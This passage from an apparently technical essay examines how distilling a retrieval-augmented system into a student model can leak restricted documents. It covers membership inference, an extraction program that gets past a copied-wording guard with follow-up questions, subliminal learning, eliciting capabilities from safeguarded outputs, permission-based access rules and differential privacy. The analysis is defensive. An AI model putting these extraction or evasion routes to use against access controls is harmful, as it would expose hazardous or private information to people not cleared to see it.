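| 100 invented questions | 0.650 | about 10½ minutes |
| The test question itself | 0.988 | about 9 seconds |

Distillation can copy the answer to one known question quickly and almost completely, but copying everything in a passage is slow and gives diminishing returns. At 100 questions per passage, distilling a store of 10,000 passages would take a million questions and still fail to transfer about a third of the performance. That much activity would be hard to miss in an audit log, although the log would show fewer searches than training questions, because one retrieved passage can support many questions. Somebody who already knows which detail is missing needs far fewer questions. This is a concern for stores of hazardous knowledge, where a few details may account for most of the danger.

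The variety of the training conversations matters as well as their number. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used five kinds of prompt instead of one to start the model's conversations with itself, accuracy on the medical benchmark rose from 43.6% to 48.4%. The change made no significant difference on a set of questions about research papers, perhaps because those questions needed less reasoning.

Repeated training is necessary, but it can teach the student to recite a document without learning to use it. In the idealised kiln example, the student needed about five steps to become reliable, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found that answers kept improving with longer training on fresh synthetic conversations. When they instead trained a cartridge to predict a document's raw text, it memorised the text almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question. A student trained this way could recite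 document C and still fail to tell Ana what to set the kiln to.

A poor closed-book score also does not prove that the knowledge stayed out of the weights. In RING, the final stage of training rewards the model for finding the right passage in its own memory, and this stage raised accuracy on English news from 28.4% to 35.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to use knowledge as well as memorise it. A provider that tests a student with a few direct questions may therefore underestimate what the student has learned.

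The student model's capacity limits how much knowledge distillation can transfer. Increasing the student from 8 to 14 billion weights raised RING's English score by about six points. With the smaller model, fine-tuning all the weights reached 26.9%, compared with 21.4% for fine-tuning through a small adapter. But these results are for an archive of 170,000 documents, and a four-digit number is only about 13 bits, which any language model can store. A small student might be unable to absorb a whole store but still easily learn its most sensitive numbers.

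Finally, if the student trains on written answers, those answers have to contain the fact in some form. If Ana asked only why her glaze cracks, and the teacher replied that her kiln was too hot for the clay, her file has no digits for a student to learn. Training on the teacher's probabilities can pass on a number that no answer contains. Where the teacher wrote "the recommended setting", it may have given "7294" a probability of, say, 0.05. Training would then push the student towards 0.05 as well, and a reviewer who read every answer would not find the number.

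### Detecting which records trained a student

Experiments on a related question confirm that a student can carry traces of text it never saw. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained students on-policy on problems in mathematics, medicine and programming. The student saw only the problem, while the teacher also saw a reference answer. They then tried to tell from the finished student which records had supervised its training, a task known as membership inference.

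The obvious method is to check whether the student finds the reference answer unusually probable. It barely worked, because on-policy training doesn't teach the student to write that answer. Lu and colleagues looked instead at what the student writes now. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the student a problem with its reference answer, and have it write eight new responses.
2. Compute how probable each token of those responses is for the student, and for eight comparison models trained in the same way on other records.
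3. Score the tokens that the student finds more probable than any comparison model does.

For a token at position t, the gap is

dₜ = ln p_student(t) − max ln p_comparison(t)

where the maximum is over the eight comparison models. Positive gaps count in full and negative gaps count slightly against the record. The average over all tokens is the record's score. Taking the maximum matters because training on other problems of the same kind also makes many tokens more probable. In one of the mathematics tests, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so a plain average over the response would have buried the signal.

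Across 15 students, the method reached a mean AUROC (the AUC of the watermark tests) of 0.875, while the strongest existing method for each student averaged 0.614. However, the best of the existing methods reached 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to the same newly written responses. Most of the improvement therefore came from examining the student's own writing, and a smaller part came from the new scoring method.

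The method detected 21% to 74% of the used records, depending on the student, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused ones. A version that needs only the student's text, not its probabilities, scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

The method detects whether a record was used but doesn't recover its contents. Running it requires already having both the problem and its reference answer. In the tile company example, it could help someone who holds document C find out whether C was used to supervise a student, but it would not give Ben the kiln setting. A hospital might reasonably worry about such detection, because the fact that a patient's case is in a training set can itself be private. For hazardous knowledge, the main danger is the content, which this method doesn't reveal.

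It might even help a store's owner, who has the documents and wants to know whether a customer trained on them. The owner could combine weak evidence from many records, which should be more convincing than a result for any one record. But Lu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the student's starting model, its teacher and the training setup, and has similar data for training the comparison models. An owner would know the teacher but could only guess at much of the rest. Poorly matched comparison models make the test less accurate. When the researchers trained them on a different collection of mathematics problems, the score for one student fell from 0.916 to 0.772.

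### Control after a student exists

The store owner's remaining options depend on who holds the student. A provider that distils its own system has the student's weights, the original documents and the audit log. If the log lists the documents used for each answer, the provider can find every training record that drew on C, discard those records and retrain the student from an earlier version. This is expensive, but it avoids relying on unlearning methods, which have a poor record. Without document names in the log, the provider would have to search the training records for anything that might have come from C.

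The provider can also choose where to store the knowledge. ResMem, the adapters in *Doc-to-LoRA* and the cartridges all leave the main model unchanged and store the learned knowledge in separate components. A provider could delete the cartridge for document C, or load it only for Ana, much as it would with the document. This works only if each component covers documents with the same permissions and nobody has copied it or trained another model on answers generated with it.

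The provider cannot control a student model trained by an outside customer. Closing the customer's account prevents further collection of outputs but does not change an existing student. If the customer releases the student's weights, the customer loses control of it too.

| | Store with no student | Provider distils its own system | Outside customer distils the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Deleting C, or removing Ana from its list, takes effect at the next search. | Deleting C leaves 7294 in the student. The provider can withdraw the student and retrain it without records based on C, or delete a separate file that holds only C. | The provider can cut off further answers. It cannot change or recall the student. |
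| Per-user gating | Ana, Ben and Cara each search only the documents they may read. | Everyone who uses the student can draw on all it learned. The provider can limit the whole student to people cleared for every document behind it, or load separate files for each user. | The customer decides who uses the student, whatever the store's permission lists say. |
| Audit log | Each entry names the user, the query and the documents returned. | The provider can log questions and answers, but the student runs no search, so no entry shows that an answer came from C. | The provider's log ends with the answers it delivered. Later use of the student leaves no entry, and a membership test offers at most statistical evidence of where its training came from. |

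## Why filtering the documents or the answers may not be enough

A provider that distils its own system could try to keep 7294 out of the student by controlling what the student trains on. It could put a filter in three places:

- On the documents. While the teacher writes the training answers, the store withholds hazardous documents such as C, so the teacher never reads them.
- On the answers. The teacher may read C, but a person or a classifier discards any answer that gives away something hazardous.
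- On the wording. Software compares each answer with the stored documents and removes any long run of words that appears in both.

Withholding C is the most thorough option, but the student then learns nothing from C, not even its harmless parts. Screening the answers keeps more of them, but it works only if the screener can recognise hazardous information however the teacher phrases it. Blocking copied wording takes little effort because it requires no judgment about what is hazardous, but it misses hazardous information that the teacher has reworded.

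After any of these steps, it is tempting to argue that every training item passed the filter, so the student is safe. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Every item in the training set passed the filter.
2. An item that passes the filter reveals nothing hazardous.
3. If no single item reveals anything hazardous, the whole set doesn't either.
4. The student learns only what a careful reader could find in the items.
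5. The student had no hazardous ability beforehand that the training could bring out.

The provider can check the first premise from its own records, but any of the others can fail. If one did, the student might still be safe, but passing the filter wouldn't prove that it was.

### Copied wording and recovered facts

A filter that blocks only matches longer than five words will let through "Set the kiln to 7294," so an item can pass and still reveal the one detail that matters.

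Liu and colleagues measured this problem with the 192 documents from their test of missing permission labels. People wrote questions about three facts in each document. A program that could not see these questions then tried to extract the document's contents from the system. It had three turns per document and chose its next question after seeing each reply. The guard removed any sequence of eight words that matched a protected document. The results below cover the 120 facts in the 40 documents that the search found.

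| Model | Copied 20 tokens in a row: no guard | Copied 20 tokens in a row: guard | Hidden facts recovered: no guard | Hidden facts recovered: guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 31.7% |

The guard stopped all copying, but Qwen3-8B still leaked 58 facts, down from 72 without it. After one question the leak rate was only 3.3%, so a single-question test would have made the guard look nearly perfect. But a training set will often include answers to several questions about the same document.

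The 48.3% may overstate the risk for a laboratory store. With the guard on, the program recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia pages but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers, and Qwen3-8B may have already known some of the Wikipedia facts. People also rated a separate sample of 18 answers for each combination of model and guard. They judged that none of the guarded answers from Qwen3-8B revealed a substantial part of the source. For Phi-4-14B, the guard reduced the share of answers that did so from 66.7% to 38.9%. But an answer could reveal much less than a substantial part of the source and still contain a kiln setting.

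Liu and colleagues didn't train a student. But distillation needs the fact to be in the answers, and this filter often leaves it there.

### Deliberately false documents

A developer could go further than filtering and replace the true documents with false ones. A model surely can't learn true hazardous facts from documents that contain none.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with proxy knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP papers. One changed advanced details into errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other scrambled the text with constant references to high-school cell biology. Mixing the false papers into the last phase of training slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice tests. On the other tests, the false papers were more likely to raise the filtered models' proxy scores than to lower them.

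The researchers hadn't expected this. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the tests, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the models a consistent set of false beliefs.

The kiln example shows how the first explanation could work. Suppose the company changes 7294 to 5310 in document C and trains a student on the result. It then tests the student on the setting with four options: 7294, a colour, a weekday and a town. The student will probably choose 7294, because it learned from the false document that the setting is a four-digit number. If the test has no options, the student's answer will be 5310.

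If this is what happened, the scores rose without any gain in hazardous knowledge. But the rewriting may also have left some true information. For the subtler version, Claude was instructed to preserve common-knowledge biology, and even a paper full of wrong details can show which subjects belong together. A developer who sees a proxy score rise after filtering therefore needs a second test, preferably one with answers as hard to guess as 7294.

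### Inference across harmless documents

Suppose one training answer gives the secret setting as 94 above the setting for blue glaze, and another gives the blue glaze setting as 7200. A screener who reads them separately could reasonably pass both. Together they show that the secret setting is 7294, so a set of items can reveal information that no single item contains.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can make this kind of inference during training, when the evidence is spread over thousands of documents. They were concerned that developers might censor dangerous facts in training text but leave indirect evidence behind. Their experiments used harmless facts. In one task, they trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short items about five cities hidden behind code names such as "City 50337". Each item gave the distance or direction between a hidden city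 and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away.

One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third picks one of them. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They had no distances in their input and wrote out no reasoning, so they must have combined the evidence during training. In another task, a model had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

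The models did worse when they were given up to 200 of the same items in their input instead of being trained on them. A model that screens training data could therefore miss something that a student model learns from it. However, the researchers didn't let the models reason in writing about the items, and a screener that can do so needs only three good distances to find Paris. Picking out which three items to combine from a million is harder.

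Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this where safety was at stake, because it would take much more complex inference. The models they tested were unreliable even on some simple tasks, and the researchers trained them on data made for the purpose. Their doubt was reasonable, but it concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models are far more capable.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It studied cases like the blue glaze, in which a model trains on two facts and has to supply a third that follows from them. One difficulty it identifies is that related facts usually appear in different parts of the training text. This difficulty offers less protection in distillation, because a teacher that has just read several passages may well put the related facts in one answer.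 *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. The answer about "94 above blue glaze" could therefore be enough by itself if the student has already read the blue setting in a public brochure.

### Subliminal learning

In these examples, a careful reader with all the items could have worked out the hidden fact, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where a reader could not. They prompted a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers began to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning, and the effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

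Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal signals in a roughly constant direction, which they calculate as

v = E[ h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

where h stands for the model's internal signals, x is a prompt, and E is the average over many prompts. This shift makes the teacher favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, and the liking for owls comes with it. In a different model, the same direction would mean something else. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student.

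This could matter for a gated store because a retrieved document is in the teacher's input, just as the owl instruction is. If the teacher has C in its input while answering an unrelated question, its answer might carry a trace of C that no screener could detect.

For a precise fact like 7294, this seems unlikely. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction doesn't transfer if a constant shift is a poor approximation of its effect, and a document about kilns probably does much more than shift the teacher in one direction. The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small adapter but not when they trained all the weights. In one test, the student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when it had the same opening instruction as in training, but only to 12.9% without it. They didn't find the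 effect in Llama 3.1. But models are often trained with adapters, so a provider can't dismiss the risk on these grounds alone.

Two works from October 2026 suggest that the effect is broader. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a new capability in this way, such as the ability to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. No student could have known those outputs beforehand, so learning them is closer to learning a secret than picking up a preference for owls is. The researchers call the result an existence proof and say that it depends heavily on the exact set-up. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes work in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered ordinary text, though it is harder to be sure that a filter has removed every visible hint from such text.

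One possible defence is to filter individual tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a small number of tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different ones, and leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents it. A provider could look for them by running its teacher with and without C and comparing the predictions. Removing them might also remove ordinary leaks, along with anything useful the student would have learned from C.

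### Leaked knowledge or better general skill

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, all of which had passed safeguards, closed about 40% of the gap between the two on a chemistry test.

That gain could have come from leaked knowledge, if the approved answers contained useful details that the weaker model lacked. It could also have come from better general skill, because a model already trained on a lot of chemistry might learn from good answers how to organise and apply that knowledge. The word "eliciting" in the title suggests that the weaker model already had much of the ability, but a chemistry test score isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

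For a gated store, a provider could separate the two by training two students on answers to the same questions, one from a teacher with access to the store and the other from a teacher without it. Any improvement that both students share can't have come from the store. If the student of the teacher with access does better, the difference probably came from the store. The provider could also add made-up facts to the store, like the kiln setting, which a student couldn't work out through general skill.

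A provider can address leaked details with a stricter filter, but a filter for hazardous content has nothing to remove when harmless answers improve a student's general skill. In that case, starting with a student whose pretraining text left out the hazardous topic would help more, because training on harmless answers can't bring out knowledge the student doesn't have.

### A student that starts from random weights

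There is also good evidence that controlling the answers can work. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. As usual, a little retraining quickly restored the Korean. They then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights. The student kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on Korean. They found similar results for models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

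In another experiment, they trained two students to match a model that had only ever seen English, starting one from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both learned to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, but the one that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean far faster. If a provider starts a new student from an old one's weights, the new student therefore inherits whatever is in them, even if the answers it is trained on contain nothing hazardous.

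Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far to move from the old weights. Increasing α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered text, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

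Lee and colleagues also tested the method on proxies for hazardous knowledge, using Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the relearning of both biology and computer security, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but the strongest results still come from small models made to forget Korean or multiplication.

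These experiments also depend on a teacher that withholds the unwanted ability. A teacher answering Ana's questions from document C is meant to give her the setting, so the findings don't support distilling the sessions of cleared users. They support only an arrangement in which the provider starts the student from fresh weights and withholds the restricted documents while the teacher writes the training answers. Fresh weights should also prevent most subliminal learning.

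### What the answers reveal

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains both why filtering can work and where it stops working. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. For distillation, it gives

I(documents; student) ≤ I(documents; answers)

where "answers" means everything left for the student to train on after filtering. The inequality holds if the documents can affect the student only through those answers. Its starting weights, in particular, must be independent of the documents.

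With 10,000 equally likely settings, the uncertainty about the kiln's setting is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If the filtered answers reveal only that the setting starts with 7, they provide log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and leave 1,000 possibilities. No training method can then make the student name the correct setting more than once in 1,000 tries on average. If the answers reveal nothing about the setting, the student can only guess among all 10,000. A filter that reduces what the answers reveal therefore lowers the limit on what the student can learn from them.

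But the guarantee covers everything the answers reveal, including patterns that no reader would notice. Subliminal learning doesn't break the inequality, because the numbers already contained the information about owls. The limit also applies to the answers as a set. Each of the two answers about blue glaze reveals almost nothing about the secret setting, but together they reveal all 13.3 bits.

The condition about independence is harder to meet in practice. A student that starts as a copy of a teacher trained on the documents fails it completely, because the documents have already shaped its weights. A student that has read related public material may fail it too. If K is that earlier knowledge, the limit becomes

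I(documents; student | K) ≤ I(documents; answers | K)

and the right side can be larger than it was without K. To a student that knows the blue setting, "94 above blue glaze" is as good as the number itself.

The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of danger. A large store contains many millions of bits, so a filter could block 99.9% of them and still let through the 13 that matter most. A provider therefore needs to know what the answers reveal about particular facts, which it can't calculate directly for ordinary text. It could put random numbers in some test documents, distil a student and count how many of the numbers the student can reproduce, but this test would only detect leaks of that kind. To limit the leakage in advance, the provider would need a method such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the probability of any output.

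## Keeping restrictions attached to derived models

A provider can filter training data to keep hazardous knowledge out of the student, or it can let the student learn from restricted documents and limit who may use the student. The tile company already has a permission list for each document, but it still needs a way to combine the lists for A, B and C into one list for a model trained on them.

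Bhatt and colleagues propose that when a company trains a public model further on its own documents, only users who may read every one of those documents should have access to the resulting model.

They prefer this to filtering because filters work only some of the time. To protect C, a filter on the model's answers would have to detect whether an answer to Ben drew on a document he isn't allowed to read, and the text of an answer doesn't show that. The rule makes this check unnecessary, because Ben can get nothing from the company's documents through the model that he couldn't get by reading them himself.

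### Sets of readers and sets of documents

To find out which models the rule allows, we can list the users in one column and the documents in another, and draw a line from each user to each document that user may read. Ana has lines to A, B and C, Ben to A and B, and Cara only to A. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document. Ana and Ben form a biclique with A and B, but adding C would break it because Ben has no line to C.

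Bhatt and colleagues' theorem is that a company can take any biclique, train a model on its documents and give the model to its users without breaking the rule. The proof is short: every user in a biclique may read every document in it, which is all the rule requires. For a given set of documents S, the largest permitted group of users is

R(S) = ⋂ L(d), taken over every document d in S

where L(d) is the permission list of d. In words, it is everyone who is on all the lists.

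| Model trained on | Who may use it | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana, Ben and Cara | 3 |
| A and B | Ana and Ben | 4 |
| A, B and C | Ana | 3 |

If the company knows whom the model is for, the software simply selects every document that all of those people may read. If it doesn't, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most lines, which is the number of users multiplied by the number of documents. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, so they use a shortcut:

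1. Take each distinct permission list as a possible group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard combinations with too few users or documents, and keep the one with the largest product.

This is likely to find the best answer when a few permission lists govern most of the documents, as is common in companies. For the tile company, it selects A and B for Ana and Ben, which leaves out the only document with a secret in it. It would probably leave out the most restricted documents in a gated store too, because they have the shortest permission lists and add few lines to the count. Bhatt and colleagues mention giving extra weight to important documents or users. An operator who wants a model for a few cleared virologists would do better to name the virologists and let the software find the documents.

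The rule also applies to shared conversations. When Ana and Ben use the assistant together, the system has to choose a model that both may use and check both people's permissions when it retrieves documents. If someone from outside the company joins, it may have to switch to the public model.

### Extending the rule to students

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their rule for models trained on documents and don't discuss students trained on a teacher's answers. What follows is an inference from their argument. If the teacher had document C in its input when it wrote an answer, C may have shaped that answer, so it should count as a training document for any student that learns from it. The full list of a student's sources would then be

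sources(student) = documents it trained on directly ∪ documents in the teacher's input for any training answer ∪ sources(teacher) ∪ sources(starting model)

and a user could have access to the student only by being on the permission list of every source.

Suppose Ana's file contains 200 answers, and the teacher had C in its input for 20 of them. A student trained on the whole file is allowed to serve only Ana. If the company removes those 20 answers before training, and the other 180 drew only on A and B, the student is allowed to serve Ben too. Any model trained on the student's answers inherits the student's sources.

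This rule avoids the hardest problems with filtering because nobody has to recognise hazardous information in an answer. Two harmless-looking answers might together reveal the kiln setting, but anyone allowed to use the student is also allowed to read the documents behind both. Hidden traces of the kind found in subliminal learning don't matter either, provided the list of sources is complete.

The main drawback is that adding a document can only shorten the list of people allowed to use the model. If each user could read any given document with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of users could read all of a set of 50. Real permissions overlap much more than that, because people in the same department tend to have access to the same files. Even so, the company has to trade the number of documents a model is trained on against the number of people who can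 use it. A model for everyone in the company can be trained only on documents that everyone may read.

The company also needs more complete records than an ordinary audit log provides. An answer in the tenth turn of a conversation may repeat a number that the model read in the second, so the record has to cover everything in the model's input, including earlier answers and summaries. It will therefore also include documents that the model ignored. If an agent runs dozens of searches for one task, its answer could carry so many restrictions that almost nobody else may train on it or use it.

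Permission lists also change. If Ana loses access to C, she should lose access to the student as well. If the company deletes C, the natural reading of the rule is that nobody may use the student until the company retrains it without C, because C has no permitted readers left. Bhatt and colleagues leave changes and mistakes in permission lists for future work. A mistake could be serious, because correcting C's list after Ben has used the student won't make him forget the kiln setting.

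The rule works only if somebody checks who the user is before each use. A provider can do this for a student model it hosts, but not for one that an outside customer has trained, or for its own student once somebody has copied the weights.

### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft has built a version of the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large organisations train models on their own documents. According to Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft, the product's first version used the shortcut described above. Microsoft tells customers that the software leaves out any file that the model's intended user groups can't open, and suggests other groups that could safely be added.

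Microsoft also recommends treating each model as a copy of its training data, and warns that deleting or changing the original documents doesn't change the model. Revoking access to those documents therefore doesn't restrict access to the model.

According to the guide for administrators, Microsoft trains the model on a snapshot of the chosen files, which keeps the permissions the files had at the time. The original files' rules on retention and data loss don't apply to the snapshot. Only the users and groups chosen during tuning can use the finished agent (the assistant built on the model), but its owner can change who has access at any time. The guide doesn't mention rechecking the documents' permission lists when this happens. If they aren't rechecked, the rule holds on the day of training but afterwards depends on the owner.

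Administrators can block an agent immediately, or delete it along with its model and snapshot. If someone whose personal data was used in training has a legal right to have it deleted, Microsoft tells the organisation to retrain the model. The product therefore has a form of revocation, but it acts on the whole model.

According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, Copilot Tuning would stop by 20 August 2026, and general release of a redesigned version was planned to begin in December. Models that customers had already tuned were to keep running in the meantime. Copilot Tuning is used with ordinary business documents, where a leak is embarrassing or expensive. An operator with hazardous documents would want the permissions checked again at every use.

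### Answers that depend little on any one document

Under the permission rule, a single answer written with C in the input is enough to keep Ben away from the student. Differential privacy offers a matter of degree instead. Let D and D′ be two stores that are identical except that one contains a document the other lacks. A system M that answers questions with some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

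Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε limits how much one document can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1, the document can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and with ε = 10 it is 22,000 times.

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, achieve this by voting:

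1. The system retrieves the relevant documents and divides them at random into groups that don't overlap.
2. It gives each group to a separate copy of the model, along with the question and the answer so far.
3. Each copy votes for the next token.
4. The system adds random noise to the vote counts, publishes the winning token and repeats the vote for the next one.

A document is in only one group, so adding or removing it changes at most one vote, and the noise makes a single vote hard to detect. But every published token reveals a little more. If each token has a privacy loss of ε₀, the total loss for T tokens is at most Tε₀. A more refined calculation gives a bound that grows roughly as √T, but a long answer still has a large privacy loss. Koga and colleagues give the example of a question about what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. The system might use up its whole privacy budget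 on "The Great Gatsby is a" and stop before "novel".

The improved version compares the votes with the token the model would have chosen without documents. If they broadly agree, the system uses that token and saves its privacy budget for words where the documents make a difference. This gave better answers than using no documents, with a privacy loss of about ε = 10 per question.

Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid using privacy budget on each token. Their system has the model answer the question separately from each of 80 documents, counts the words in the answers and releases only the most frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from the question and those words. With one small model, the score on a set of real search questions rose from 21.67 without documents to 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the documents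 often didn't help.

These budgets each cover one question. A hundred questions at ε = 10 could bring the total ε to 1,000, and a limit of e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too high to offer any protection. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own budget. A question uses up budget only for documents that pass a relevance threshold, and the system stops retrieving a document once its budget runs out. The total privacy loss then depends on how often the system uses any one document rather than on the number of questions.

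With this method, Wu and colleagues answered 100 questions within a total privacy budget of about ε = 10, usually more accurately than the same models did without documents. When every question counted against the budget of the whole store, matching that accuracy required an ε of over 1,000. They also tried to detect which records were in a store of about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. The method lowered the AUC of this membership test from about 0.6 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, though there was little leakage to begin with.

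The privacy limit is severe, however. In the main experiments, the system could use each document for only one question. Allowing five uses improved the answers but multiplied the total privacy loss by five. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated question may get a good answer only the first time. They suggest letting the system reuse its earlier answers, which adds no privacy loss. Researchers working on the same problem, whom a gated store is supposed to serve, would still use up the most important documents first.

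### Why a student inherits the guarantee

Reusing the earlier answers causes no further privacy loss because of a property called post-processing. Computation on a private system's output, including training a student model on it, cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the documents again.

To see why, let Y be the file of answers, T the training procedure and W any set of possible students. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so fix those choices and call them r. Let S be the set of answer files that would lead to a student in W. The definition applies to every set of outputs, including this one, so

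Pr[T(Y, r) ∈ W | D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(Y, r) ∈ W | D′] + δ

This holds for every r, so it also holds on average over r. The student therefore depends on any one document no more than the answers did, and the same is true of any model distilled from that student.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Tang and Wang trained a student model, but the theorem covers any use of the answers, including training. Private retrieval is therefore unusual among technical controls, because it limits an outside customer's student whether or not the customer has agreed to any terms. The provider applies the protection before releasing the answers, so copying the student's weights doesn't weaken it either.

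The condition about not consulting the documents again means that, as with the data processing inequality, the student's starting weights must not contain information from the store. The training questions must not contain any either, except for what earlier private answers revealed. If Ana has read document C and types 7294 into a question, a student trained on that question could learn the number.

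### Adding noise during training

A provider that trains its own student can apply differential privacy at that stage instead. The training program limits how far any one record can move the weights in a step, then adds random noise to the adjustment. Lu and colleagues tried this as a defence against their own membership test, with ε at about 8. They trained the same small student in three ways: adjusting all its weights, adjusting a small adapter, and adjusting an adapter with differential privacy. The first number in each cell is the student's improvement in percentage points on a test of the subject, and the second is the membership test's AUROC.

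| Training | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00 / 0.92 | +3.98 / 0.97 | +0.57 / 0.85 |
| Adapter | +2.50 / 0.65 | +2.46 / 0.79 | +0.14 / 0.66 |
| Adapter with limits and noise | +1.67 / 0.49 | +0.04 / 0.50 | +0.07 / 0.51 |

The noise defeated the membership test, but it also removed most of what the student had gained from training. In medicine, the student improved by only 0.04 points, which is probably why it revealed little about its training data. The gain in mathematics was larger, at 1.67 points, but the test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so this is only four more correct attempts out of 240. The adapter without noise kept half of the gain in mathematics and more than half in medicine, but it offers no mathematical guarantee, and the membership test still worked fairly well against it.

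Private training also works only if the person training the model chooses to use it. An outside customer who wants to copy a store's knowledge has no reason to add noise that makes the copy worse.

### Where differential privacy fails for hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy limits the influence of one document, and hazardous knowledge is often in several. Suppose k documents contain the same fact. Removing them one at a time and applying the definition at each step multiplies the limit by e^ε every time, so for all k together (leaving δ aside) it is

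Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D without the k documents) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, one document can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten documents can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. Under the voting method, if ten papers describe the same laboratory procedure, many copies of the model will receive it and vote for it, and the system will publish it. The system depends on this kind of agreement between documents to give any useful answers.

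Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy for company data on similar grounds. Sensitive information in such data tends to be spread over groups of related records, and protecting a whole group requires adding so much noise that the model is no longer worth using.

The kiln setting is in only one document, so the voting method should protect it well. Unfortunately, it would protect it from Ana too. One copy of the model would read C and vote for 7294, and the others would outvote it. A better algorithm couldn't solve this problem, because it follows from the definition. Suppose Ana is to get the right number nine times out of ten when C is in the store, compared with one time in 10,000 when it isn't. Then, ignoring δ,

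0.9 ≤ e^ε · 0.0001, so ε ≥ ln 9,000 ≈ 9.1

With ε that high, a student model trained on the answers could also give the number nine times out of ten without violating the guarantee. At ε = 10, the budget in the retrieval experiments, the limit on the probability of revealing a four-digit number is above 1, so it rules nothing out. The real leakage might be much smaller, as it seems to have been in Lu and colleagues' tests, but an operator would be relying on measurements rather than the guarantee.

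Differential privacy suits a hospital better than a store of hazardous knowledge. The hospital wants a model to learn what is true of many patients without revealing anything about any one of them, whereas the useful knowledge in a hazardous store is often the same knowledge that must be kept secret. Differential privacy could still protect incidental secrets in the store, such as a patient's details in a case report.

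A provider could also give Ana ordinary answers and use private retrieval only to generate training answers. That would keep 7294 out of the student while keeping the store useful to her. But withholding C from the teacher would be a simpler way to do the same, and private retrieval would still let repeated hazardous facts reach the student.

### Keeping gated sessions out of training

The simplest policy for the provider's general model is never to train it on sessions that used restricted documents. The permission rule leads to the same policy, because everyone may use the general model and so it may learn only from documents that everyone may read.

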